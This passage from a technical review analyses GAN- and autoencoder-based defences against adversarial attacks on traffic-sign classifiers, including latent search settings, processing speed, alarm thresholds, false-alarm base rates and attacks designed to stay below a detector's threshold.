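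AR-GAN's generator isn't conditioned on class, so that conflict can't arise. But Mariani and colleagues argue that an ordinary GAN also neglects rare classes, because it can fool the discriminator well enough with common ones. A defence that uses such a GAN would probably reconstruct a rare sign as a common sign of similar shape and colour, even without an attack.

Training a separate GAN for each class avoids competition between classes but leaves fewer images for each GAN. When Mariani and colleagues trained a GAN on 3,000 photographs of one kind of object, it collapsed to a single image. AR-GAN had fewer than 1,000 images for two classes. This is a reason to check whether AR-GAN's generator collapsed, but it doesn't show that it did, because signs vary much less than photographs of animals or vehicles and the two groups used different losses.

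Their remedy, BAGAN, starts from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds it. They trained the autoencoder on all classes together and initialised the GAN with its weights, so that what it learned about triangles from common warning signs could help with rare ones. They also gave the discriminator a single output, either a class or "fake", to remove the conflict between the two goals. Unlike ACGAN, BAGAN did not draw the wrong class.

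The training loss may not reveal any of these failures. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that the Wasserstein loss fell as image quality improved, but the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that discriminator loss may track visible quality poorly. These checks are more direct:

| Failure | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Generate a few hundred random images and look for repeats. Count how often each class appears. |
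| Blurred digits | Rebuild unaltered speed-limit signs and measure accuracy on the number, not just the type of sign. |
| One sign rebuilt as another | Tabulate the true class against Classifier 1's answer on the rebuilt image, class by class. |
| Memorised training images | Compare reconstruction errors on training signs with those on physical signs the GAN has never had. |

An overall accuracy figure can hide all four. If a class makes up 0.5% of the test images and the generator rebuilds every one as something else, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a poorly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, so these checks should come before any test of robustness.

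### Whether newer datasets remove the limit

Later work has made images of rare signs easier to obtain, but by using the GAN for a smaller part of the task. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) produced 105,500 synthetic images, 500 for each of 211 German sign classes. They note that earlier sign GANs produced partly imprecise shapes and needed training images that are hard to collect for rare signs.

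This GAN starts from a clean template of the sign, with marks showing where dirt and wear should go, and generates a realistic worn surface. Rendering software then adds the viewing angle, lighting, shadows and camera blur. The GAN learned from small patches of just over 200 worn signs, with their colours shuffled, so it can be applied to sign types that were not among them.

A classifier trained only on these synthetic images scored 98.3% on the real German benchmark, compared with 99.9% for one trained on the benchmark's own images. This is good evidence that synthetic images can supplement the rare classes when training a classifier, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a GAN defence, because small differences between rendered and real signs may not change a classifier's prediction, while every such difference adds to the reconstruction error.

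The Synset GAN also can't replace AR-GAN's generator, because its input is a template of a known sign and a defence has to work on signs that haven't been identified yet. A defender could instead train a generator of AR-GAN's type on the 211 classes and measure how well it rebuilds real photographs of each class. Sielemann and colleagues cover only German signs, so a defender working with American signs would first have to make the images.

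## Cleaning an image before it is classified

A trained GAN can clean an incoming image in two ways. Defense-GAN and AR-GAN use projection, which replaces the image with the closest one the generator can produce. Projection is slow, but it needs no examples of attacks. Other defences train a network to turn an altered image into a clean one in a single pass, which takes milliseconds. Most of these networks learn from examples of attacks and may do badly against attacks unlike those examples.

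### Searching for the closest image

There is no formula for turning an image back into a latent vector. To rebuild an image *x*, the system has to search for the *z* that minimises ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖². It uses gradient descent, as in training, but keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only *z*. The algorithm that Samangouei and colleagues designed for Defense-GAN has two settings, the number of steps *L* and the number of random restarts *R*:

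1. Draw *R* latent vectors at random.
2. Generate an image from each vector and compute its reconstruction error, ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖².
3. Compute the gradient of each error with respect to its latent vector, and move the vector a small step against the gradient: *z* ← *z* − η∇‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖², where η is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each vector has moved *L* times.
5. Keep the vector with the smallest error, *z*\*.
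6. Classify *G*(*z*\*) and discard the original image.

(The Defense-GAN paper's appendix prints a plus sign in step 3, which would make the match worse unless η is negative.)

The restarts are necessary because the error has many local minima, which are latent vectors where any small change makes the match worse even though a much better match exists elsewhere. A search for a stop sign might start near the latent vectors for speed-limit signs and settle on whichever speed-limit sign looks most like the input. More starting points make it more likely that at least one search finds the closest image, but Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018) point out in *AutoGAN* that even the best of several random searches can end up far from it.

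### Setting the number of steps and restarts

Samangouei and colleagues measured the effect of both settings on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to attack a substitute classifier, then gave the altered digits to a Defense-GAN system whose classifier they had trained on rebuilt digits. These figures are still a good guide to how the search behaves, although they date from 2018 and researchers have since defeated Defense-GAN with attacks designed for it.

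| Steps (*L*) | Restarts (*R*) | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 10 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Two tests, each with 100 steps and 10 restarts, gave accuracies of 98.1% and 97.3% on unaltered digits, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

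Restarts greatly improve accuracy on unattacked digits, from 70% with one start to 86% with two and 95% with five. If each search failed independently, and the system always kept a successful one, two starts would give 91% and five would give 99.8%. The measured values are lower probably because some digits are hard to match from almost any starting point.

More steps help on unaltered digits all the way to 1,600. Under attack, accuracy peaks at about 93% between 400 and 800 steps and then falls to 91%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search also rebuilds some of the perturbation. The reason is that the system doesn't have the original image *x*, only the attacked one, *x* + δ, so it minimises

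‖*G*(*z*) − (*x* + δ)‖².

If the generator reproduced the original digit exactly, the remaining error would be ‖δ‖². If it could add a tenth of the perturbation (*G*(*z*) = *x* + 0.1δ), the error would fall to 0.81‖δ‖², and the search would select that image instead. The early steps probably fix the digit's overall shape, because this reduces the error most, and the later steps fit finer detail. That detail is genuine unless the digit has been attacked, in which case it includes part of the perturbation.

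The best search length therefore depends on the attack. Samangouei and colleagues warn that *L* and *R* may be hard to tune without knowing the attack. A defender who tunes the search only on unaltered images will tend to make it too long.

This could be a problem for AR-GAN. Salek and colleagues chose 2,250 steps and 20 restarts because that combination gave the highest accuracy on their test images, but they don't say whether they had attacked those images first. Their search uses more steps than any in the table, but step counts aren't directly comparable between generators, since one system may take much larger steps than another. Repeating the tuning on attacked images from the validation set would be an easy way to check whether 2,250 steps is too many.

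Salek and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of restarts at first and then fell. Keeping the best of more searches should make the match closer, so apparently a closer match can be worse for classification. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) found a clearer case in *Invert and Defend*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared ordinary gradient search with an encoder, a second network that estimates the latent vector directly from the image. The search matched the pixels more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.03 compared with the encoder's 0.10. But it preserved the content less well, and a classifier labelled only 44% of its images correctly, compared with 59% of the encoder's.

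### Cleaning in a single pass

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, used a generator whose input is the image itself instead of a latent vector. They attacked the training images with FGSM, gave the generator the altered versions, and trained it to output the originals. The generator's loss has two parts:

0.7 × (mean squared difference from the original) + 0.3 × (adversarial loss).

The first part pulls each pixel back towards its original value. The second falls when the discriminator takes the output for an unaltered image. They updated the generator twice in each round of training, because the discriminator otherwise learned too quickly. For small images the generator has only four layers: two reduce the resolution and two restore it. (Anyone rebuilding APE-GAN should use a standard discriminator loss. The one in the paper rewards the discriminator for classifying cleaned images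 as unaltered.)

On CIFAR-10, APE-GAN cut the classifier's error rate under FGSM from 77.8% to 26.4%. It also worked against some attacks that were not in its training data, such as DeepFool, where the error rate of a different classifier fell from 98.3% to 19.2%. It did less well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. Under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the number of changed pixels, the classifier still got 46.9% of the cleaned images wrong.

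The error rate also depended on the size of the perturbation. Shen and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.1. When they doubled ε in the test, the error rate rose from 26.4% to 45.2%, and at ε = 0.4 it reached 63.4%. A defender using this method therefore has to guess both the kind of attack and its strength. Projection requires no such guess during training, but the defender still has to make part of it when setting *L*.

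One way to reduce the guesswork is to let the attacks change during training. *Collaborative Defense-GAN for protecting adversarial attacks on classification system* (Laykaviriyakul and Phaisangittisagul, 2023) does this with DiscoGAN, a design that learns to translate between two collections of images. An attacker model turns training images into adversarial examples, and a defender model reconstructs the originals. The two models compete and train in alternation, so the perturbations keep changing. The paper reports promising results on three benchmark datasets. Salek and colleagues object that the defender is still trained only on the attacker's examples, which doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. The objection is fair, but AR-GAN's training on unaltered images doesn't guarantee that protection either.

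A network trained to clean images altered by one attack may protect less well against others. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, trained six copies of a single-pass network, each on one kind of attack, and tested every copy against seven kinds. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copy trained on PGD restored accuracy to 71.1% under PGD and 73.8% under DeepFool, but only to 27.8% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The copy trained on AutoAttack reached 70.8% under AutoAttack and at least 64.5% under every other attack. A defender who can train on only one attack should probably use the strongest one available. But in these tests, as in APE-GAN's, the attacker targeted only the classifier. Later attacks that took APE-GAN into account defeated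 it.

Training on attacked images can also inflate the results. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 89.6% of unaltered images, but 94.6% of images that they had attacked with FGSM and then cleaned. Cleaning should not make an attacked image easier to classify than the original. One possible explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on many attacked images could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. If so, accuracy would be lower against an attacker who computed the perturbation in another way.

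A defence that cleans an image in a single pass can be trained without attack examples. Lindqvist and colleagues built AutoGAN around an autoencoder and a discriminator that also classifies the rebuilt image. Trained without attacked images, it classified 89% of MNIST digits correctly in one FGSM test, compared with 1% for an ordinary classifier. Such a system is as fast as APE-GAN and, like AR-GAN, needs no attacked images for training, but this test covered only one simple attack on digits.

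Tests of any cleaning method should also compare it with simply rounding the pixel values. Shen and colleagues stored their adversarial examples as decimal numbers because rounding seriously weakened them. Zhang and colleagues found that saving and reloading attacked images noticeably improved accuracy. If a defender tests on unrounded examples, a GAN may get credit for removing perturbations that a camera's image format would have removed anyway.

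### Speed

Zhang and colleagues report 2.1 to 3.5 milliseconds per image for their single-pass network. Two defences based on variational autoencoders, which also clean an image in one pass, are similarly fast. *PuVAE* (2019) reports 0.114 seconds for a batch of 128 digits, or about 0.9 milliseconds each, and *Defense-VAE* (2018) reports 9 seconds for 1,000 images, or 9 milliseconds each. Diffusion models are a slower kind of image generator, but *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports using one to clean a much larger photograph in 0.1 seconds.

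Published times per image for Defense-GAN vary widely. Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.68 seconds with 200 steps and 10 restarts, and *Defense-VAE* reports 0.44 seconds with the same settings. The time in *PuVAE* works out at 0.12 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues give 2.5 to 3.8 seconds. Hardware, batch size and search settings probably explain most of the differences, so a defender needs to time the search on the computer that will run it.

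These papers also differ on how much time restarts add. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the steps have to run in sequence, and doubling *L* roughly doubles the time. Restarts are independent and can run side by side. In Samangouei and colleagues' timings at 200 steps, a single start took 0.54 seconds and 20 restarts took 0.83. But in *Defense-VAE*, doubling the restarts from 10 to 20 doubled the time for 1,000 images. The results probably differ because a graphics processor can add searches in almost no extra time only while it has spare capacity. In a car, where other programs need the same processor, it is safer to assume that the time grows with *L* × *R*.

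For AR-GAN, *L* × *R* is 2,250 × 20, so the system generates about 45,000 images to classify one sign and computes a gradient back through the generator for each. Salek and colleagues report an average delay of 0.6 seconds per sign, including classification. In that time a car travels 8.3 metres at 50 km/h and 16.7 metres at 100 km/h.

A car might have to wait longer than 0.6 seconds for an answer about a single sign. Over 2,250 consecutive steps, 0.6 seconds is only 0.27 milliseconds per step. Defense-GAN, with the same number of restarts, took about 4 milliseconds per step on its older hardware, or 15 times as long. Newer processors may account for the whole difference, but Salek and colleagues averaged the delay over all the test images and don't say whether they processed them one at a time. If they ran many images together, 0.6 seconds is only each image's share of the total time.

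### Whether 0.6 seconds is fast enough

Salek and colleagues consider AR-GAN's 0.6-second delay acceptable because it is "much lower" than the average time human drivers take to recognise a sign. They cite a driving-simulator study by Liu and Deng that put this time at 0.5 to 2 seconds, but 0.6 seconds is slightly longer than the lower end of that range. The drivers' time also includes noticing the sign, whereas AR-GAN's starts after a detector has found the sign and software has cropped and scaled it.

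The delay may still be tolerable for one sign. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop. The extra 8.3 metres means it has to read a stop sign from about 40 metres away. That is harder because the sign takes up fewer pixels, but a good camera might manage it.

Processing time is a bigger problem when several signs are in view over many frames. If three signs are in view for three seconds and the camera takes 30 frames per second, it supplies 270 sign images. At 0.6 seconds per image, AR-GAN can process five of them, fewer than two per sign. Systems that read signs from video can combine the classifications from many frames, so that one blurred or badly rebuilt image doesn't decide the result. AR-GAN would largely lose this safeguard unless the car had enough computing power to run many searches at once. A single-pass network that takes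 3.5 milliseconds per image could process all 270 in under a second.

Salek and colleagues also argue that car computers are powerful enough. They compare NVIDIA's Drive Thor, an in-vehicle computer rated at 2,000 trillion operations per second, with the A100 processors they used for training, rated at 312 trillion. In their view, a car only has to run trained models, which is much less work than training them. That is true of the classifier, but the latent search computes gradients through the generator thousands of times, much as training does. A higher peak rate may also not speed up a single search much, because its 2,250 small steps have to run one after another and may leave most of the processor idle. The paper also doesn't say whether the two ratings assume the same numerical precision, which strongly affects such figures. Measuring the search on a car computer while the rest of the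 driving software runs would give much better evidence.

A faster search may be possible. Lin and colleagues started gradient descent once, from their encoder's estimate, instead of restarting it from random points. They say the search then needs very few steps, although their own defence tests used 1,000, which is still 45 times fewer than AR-GAN's 45,000. However, the encoder also gives an attacker an easy way to compute gradients through the defence, and Lin and colleagues used it this way themselves.

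### The cost on unaltered signs

AR-GAN classifies 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 99.7% for JPEG compression, one of the simpler defences, in the same tests. With about 312 test images, that is roughly 16 errors compared with one. Salek and colleagues explain that AR-GAN reconstructs the input completely, whereas the simpler methods modify it.

The reconstruction can go wrong even when nobody has attacked the image. The generator may be unable to produce the sign, for example because the training images contained nothing like its angle or lighting. As Lin and colleagues note, a generator can't represent many of the images in its own training set. Even if it can produce the sign, the search may stop at a local minimum. And if the search finds the closest image, that image may show a different sign, as in the earlier example of the 30 and the 80.

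These failures need different remedies. A defender can find out which one is causing the errors by generating a few hundred images from known latent vectors and running the search on them. The generator can produce these images exactly, so any large error comes from the search, and more steps or restarts should reduce it. If the search rebuilds generated images well but real signs badly, the problem is the generator, and a longer search won't fix it.

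Single-pass networks usually lose less accuracy on unaltered images. APE-GAN raised the error rate on these images only from 9.9% to 10.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% for ImageNet. Its generator receives the whole image and can pass most of it through unchanged, including details it never learned to generate. AR-GAN's generator receives only a short latent vector, so any detail the vector can't express is lost. This restriction is also meant to keep the perturbation out, so a defender can't simply relax it to recover the lost accuracy.

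## Flagging suspicious images instead of cleaning them

AR-GAN cleans every image and never raises an alarm. The system that Salek and colleagues describe always returns a class of sign, however badly the rebuilt image matches the original. An alarm would be cheap to add, because the search already computes the reconstruction error to choose between its restarts. Samangouei and colleagues proposed this for Defense-GAN. The system raises an alarm when

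‖*G*(*z*\*) − *x*‖² > τ,

where τ is a threshold set by the defender.

### Choosing the threshold

The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered images that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ increases both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked image has a larger error than a random unaltered one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

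A defender can set τ without examples of attacks. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2021) suggests starting from the highest false positive rate the defender can tolerate. For a rate of 5%, the defender reconstructs a set of unaltered sign images and sets τ to the value that 5% of the reconstruction errors exceed. The true positive rate then depends on the attack.

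To see how, let *r* be the difference between an unaltered sign and its rebuilt version. If the attacker adds δ and the search still returns the same rebuilt image, the error becomes

‖*r* + δ‖² = ‖*r*‖² + 2*r*·δ + ‖δ‖².

When δ is unrelated to *r*, the middle term is close to zero, so the attack adds about ‖δ‖² to the error. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that is at most 31 for an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and at most 3 for a budget of 8/255. As an invented example, suppose that errors on unaltered signs are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A threshold τ of 16.6 then gives a 5% false positive rate. The larger attack raises the mean error to 41, and the detector flags nearly all the altered images. The smaller attack raises it only to 13, and the detector flags about 19% of them. Salek and colleagues report accuracies rather than reconstruction errors, so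 their paper doesn't show where AR-GAN's threshold would lie.

Samangouei and colleagues measured ROC curves on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using every test image and a version of it altered by black-box FGSM. Detection improved with more search steps and improved greatly with more restarts. Restarts probably help because a search that gets stuck leaves a large error even on an unaltered image, which makes the image look like an attack. As expected, very small perturbations were difficult to detect at low false positive rates.

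### GAN detectors on photographs and signs

Reconstruction error works less well on more varied images. Wang and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. Their reconstruction-error detector scored 0.15 to 0.16 on handwritten digits but only 0.018 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10 photographs, which is close to guessing. The generator rebuilt even unaltered photographs badly.

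Their best detector on CIFAR-10 used the discriminator instead, and scored 0.18 to 0.19. This discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real and a probability for each class. If an attack makes the classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit, the discriminator may still give "speed limit" a low probability, in which case the detector flags the image. This detector needs one pass through a network, whereas the latent search took about 300 steps per digit.

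AR-GAN's discriminator can't flag images this way because it doesn't output a class. A defender would have to train another GAN. Wang and colleagues used ACGAN, which collapsed on rare German traffic signs in tests by Mariani and colleagues.

There appears to be only one published attempt to use a GAN detector on traffic signs, and it failed. In *DDR-ID*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) compared several detectors on German stop signs, using 780 images for training and 270 unaltered and 20 attacked images for testing. One was AnoGAN, a detector from medical imaging that combines reconstruction error with the discriminator's output. It did not converge, which they attribute to the small amount of data. AR-GAN had only about 940 training images, though its gradient penalty may have made training easier.

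In the same comparison, an autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUC of 79.1%, and the best method, which compares each sign with a learned template, reached 83.2%. With only 20 attacked images, that gap could easily be due to chance. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) reports that its autoencoder beat its baselines on a test of the same size. The autoencoder removes the perturbation as it rebuilds the sign, so the rebuilt sign differs from the attacked one. A GAN detector relies on the same effect.

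### An autoencoder on all 43 German classes

Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of this idea on traffic signs in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*. They used the full German benchmark, scaled to 50 × 50 pixels, and their classifier labelled 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly. They attacked it with FGSM and PGD at seven values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. At ε = 0.1, FGSM cut its accuracy to 25.5%. They don't give the number of PGD steps or describe any attack that takes the autoencoders into account.

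They built three autoencoders:

- An image detector, trained to rebuild unaltered signs. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm.
- A cleaner, trained to turn attacked signs into the originals, much like APE-GAN.
- A feature detector, which rebuilds the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the image.

At best, the cleaner raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points under FGSM (at ε = 0.04) and about 30 under PGD (at ε = 0.03). Martinović and colleagues themselves consider these gains inadequate for self-driving cars.

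The image detector did best at ε = 0.1, with a recall (true positive rate) of 93.86% and a precision of 94.9%. Precision is the share of flagged images that were actually attacked. If half the test images were attacked, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. The detector did not work well at low ε, which is unsurprising because a perturbation at ε = 0.02 adds a twenty-fifth as much squared error as one at 0.1.

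The feature detector was meant to solve that problem. A small perturbation grows as it passes through the classifier. At ε = 0.02, the features of attacked signs differed from those of unaltered signs by 81% on average. The detector's detection rate rose from 72% to 100% as ε increased, but its false positive rate was about 70%. Martinović and colleagues accept that many false alarms because a missed attack could make a car run a stop sign, while a false alarm only triggers a cautious response.

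That argument is weak for small perturbations, which were the reason for building this detector. The false positive rate depends only on the unaltered images and the threshold, so it is the same for every ε. A detector that flagged 70% of images at random would catch 70% of attacks, so a detection rate of 72% is barely better than chance.

The image detector uses an autoencoder rather than a GAN, so it needs no discriminator or latent search. But it applies the same test as a GAN detector, an error threshold learned from unaltered signs, so both should have trouble detecting small perturbations. Their detection and false-alarm rates may still differ, and either could do better. An autoencoder receives the attacked image directly and may learn to copy perturbations, which would hide them, while a GAN may rebuild ordinary signs less accurately, which would cause more false alarms.

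Detectors trained on examples of the attack can perform much better. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a detector that separated altered from unaltered images of German signs with 99.1% accuracy even at ε = 4/255. The detector was designed to find altered images in training data, and it was trained on the same kind of perturbation it was tested on. Wang and colleagues warn that such detectors may fail on attacks they weren't trained on.

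### How many alarms would be real

On the road, nearly all images are unaltered, so even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Assume that a car reads 200 signs a day, that the detector checks each sign once, and that one sign in a million has been attacked. Assume also that the detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 5%, roughly the image detector's best result. The car then has

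200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day.

It meets an attacked sign about once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. The chance that any given alarm is real is

(0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.000019,

or about 1 in 50,000. The same detector that had a precision of 95% in the laboratory would have a precision of 0.002% in this car. With the feature detector's 70%, there would be 140 false alarms a day.

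Nobody knows how often attackers would target signs, so one in a million is only a guess. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, still only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Reducing the false positive rate helps more directly. It would have to be about 0.017% to produce one false alarm a month.

Detectors for a single attack can get close to that. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes one that looks for the bright patches a near-infrared display leaves in the camera image. Over more than 180,000 images, its false positive rate was at most 0.03%, or about one false alarm every 17 days at 200 signs a day. It missed between 1% and 45% of attacks, depending on the sign, the light and the size of the display. It isn't designed to detect any other attack.

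### Dirt, snow and unfamiliar signs

The false positive rate on a car is also likely to be higher than in the laboratory. Anything the generator can't produce raises the reconstruction error, whether or not it is an attack. Suppose snow covers a tenth of a 32 × 32 sign, about 102 pixels, and changes each colour value there by 0.5. If the generator can't produce snow, the error rises by

102 × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 77,

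about 25 times as much as an attack with a budget of 8/255. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would flag almost every snowy sign.

Ordinary blur can cause a false alarm. The images that Lin, Li and colleagues' method ranked as most anomalous included unaltered stop signs that were blurred or photographed from a bad angle. The German benchmark contains only daytime images, filmed in March, October and November, so night-time signs and types of sign missing from the training data would probably also raise the error. A defender should therefore set the threshold using images from every season and time of day in which the car will drive, and report false alarms separately for each condition.

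### What the car can do with an alarm

Research on detectors often leaves open what should happen after an image is rejected. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), for example, reports nearly 100% recall for limited L2 perturbations but assumes that the operator already has a fallback for rejected images. Martinović and colleagues suggest human intervention, choosing another route, or checking the system again. With ten false alarms a day, the first response can't disrupt the drive much.

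The car could act only after three alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would reduce the false positive rate from 5% to 0.0125%, or one false alarm every 40 days, and the detection rate to 86%. But the errors aren't independent, because a snowy sign is snowy in every frame. The car would also travel 25 metres at 50 km/h during three consecutive searches of 0.6 seconds each. A detector can also use changes between frames. The one in *AD²* (2026), tested in a driving simulator, takes two consecutive sets of images from three cameras.

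The car could also consult its map. If the mapped speed limit matches the classifier's answer, the car can probably ignore the alarm. Otherwise it can use the lower limit, though the map may be out of date. Without a map, the car could compare the answer with another classifier's. The dissertation *Defense Mechanisms for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Traffic Signs Recognition* proposes comparing predictions on several versions of the image, including an inverted one. A GAN can also provide a replacement answer. For detected attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ruled out the classifier's answer and took the discriminator's most probable remaining class, which was correct 83% to 84% of the time.

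Slowing down is reasonable if those checks fail and the sign might be a stop sign, but braking hard for false alarms could cause rear-end collisions. Handing control to the driver should be the last resort, because a driver who has to take over ten times a day for no reason will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. This option is also unavailable in a car without a driver.

Any disruptive response to a flagged image also gives attackers a new target. An attacker who can't make the car misread a sign could still trigger an alarm, for example by smearing mud on the sign.

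### Attacking below the threshold

An attacker who knows about the detector can treat the threshold as another constraint. The attack then looks for a perturbation that makes the classifier wrong while satisfying both

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖*G*(*z*\*) − (*x* + δ)‖² ≤ τ,

where *z*\* is the latent vector that the search finds for the altered image. The second condition may not restrict the attacker much. In the earlier example, the threshold was 16.6 and the average unaltered sign had an error of 10, so an attack that adds 3 usually passes without any special effort. The attacker can also choose δ so that the term 2*r*·δ is negative, which moves the image closer to its rebuilt version and leaves more room for changes that fool the classifier.

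Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their discriminator-based detector, with the threshold set for a 14% false positive rate. An attacker who knew only the classifier almost never got past the detector, but one who knew both could defeat the whole system on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images if the perturbation was large enough. The perturbation had to be larger than for the classifier alone, so the detector did make the attack harder. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, so it lowers the discriminator's outputs, which would make an alarm more likely.) A detector based on the latent search is harder to attack because the attacker has to account for how *z*\* changes with δ.

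## What AR-GAN's published tests show

Salek and colleagues tested AR-GAN on unaltered signs and under FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, with a black-box and a white-box version of each attack. They compared it with four simple filters that also change the image before classification:

- Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to every pixel value.
- JPEG compression, here at 50% quality, discards fine detail.
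- Feature squeezing cuts each colour value to 4 bits, which leaves 16 brightness levels.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each system classified correctly.

| Attack | AR-GAN | Gaussian augmentation | JPEG compression | Feature squeezing | Median smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
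| Black-box FGSM | 94.6 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| Black-box DeepFool | 94.6 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Black-box Carlini-Wagner | 95.5 | 94.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Black-box PGD | 93.3 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| White-box FGSM | 92.7 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 68.4 |
| White-box DeepFool | 92.7 | 73.8 | 61.3 | 32.3 | 42.8 |
| White-box Carlini-Wagner | 93.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 26.2 | 38.7 |
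| White-box PGD | 91.7 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 48.9 |

These tests used ε = 0.1 for FGSM, DeepFool and PGD. In a second set, Salek and colleagues varied ε from 0.05 to 0.2. AR-GAN's accuracy stayed above 90% under every white-box attack except PGD at ε = 0.15 and 0.2, where it fell to about 87%.

### The case for AR-GAN

AR-GAN was 12 to 19 percentage points more accurate than the best filter under white-box attack. Its accuracy was also more consistent across the four attacks, varying by less than two points, compared with more than 40 for feature squeezing.

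This is more impressive because AR-GAN was trained without attacked images, so it can't simply have learned to remove one kind of perturbation. The attacks also work in different ways, so a defence that happened to suit one would probably have done worse against another.

When ε doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 under PGD, AR-GAN's accuracy fell by about five percentage points, whereas the filters' accuracy dropped abruptly. Salek and colleagues attribute AR-GAN's slow decline to the generator's training on unaltered signs.

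The results are direct evidence about one realistic attacker, who has extracted the classifier from a car but doesn't know that a GAN rebuilds the images before they reach the classifier. AR-GAN seems to protect well against this attacker for two kinds of sign.

The black-box results add almost nothing to this case. With JPEG compression, the classifier made one error in each of the four black-box tests, the same as with no attack, so there was hardly any damage for AR-GAN to prevent. Salek and colleagues conclude that all the defences are resilient to black-box attacks, but they report no results for an undefended classifier, which they would need to show that the same images succeed without a defence. They also don't describe the attacker's substitute model. Black-box attacks can do far more damage than this. In the Defense-GAN experiments, Samangouei and colleagues found that black-box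 FGSM cut the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70%.

### What 313 images and two classes can show

The percentages in the table match a test set of 313 images. AR-GAN misclassified 16 of them with no attack, 21 under white-box Carlini-Wagner, 23 under FGSM, 23 under DeepFool and 26 under PGD.

If the images were a random sample of signs, an accuracy of 92.7% would have a 95% margin of error of

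1.96 × √(0.927 × 0.073 / 313) ≈ 0.029,

or about three percentage points either way. AR-GAN's lead over the filters is far too large to be luck. Even the narrowest gap, under FGSM, is 38 images.

The differences between AR-GAN's own scores may be due to chance. It made two fewer errors under black-box Carlini-Wagner than on unaltered images, which can't be a real benefit of the attack. The latent search starts from random points, so a borderline sign may be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Salek and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, so nobody can tell whether PGD, with 26 errors, is harder for AR-GAN than Carlini-Wagner, with 21.

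At ε = 0.1, the white-box attacks caused only five to ten extra errors. Either the reconstruction removes nearly all of the perturbation whatever the attacker does, or the attacks did not target the system under test.

The comparison also slightly favoured AR-GAN, because Salek and colleagues chose its generator and search settings on these same test images but took most of the filters' settings from earlier papers. This may have slightly increased AR-GAN's 12-point lead, but it can't explain a lead that large.

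Having only two classes makes every score look better. Guessing would be right about half the time, so AR-GAN's 16 errors on unaltered signs could mean that it rebuilt about 32 signs so badly that the classifier had to guess, and guessed half of them correctly. With the 43 classes of the German benchmark, nearly all of those guesses would be wrong. The error rate on unaltered signs would then be about 10%, even if the generator had become no worse. (Scores far below 50%, such as the 26.2% for feature squeezing, have a different cause. There the attack is reliably pushing images into the other class.)

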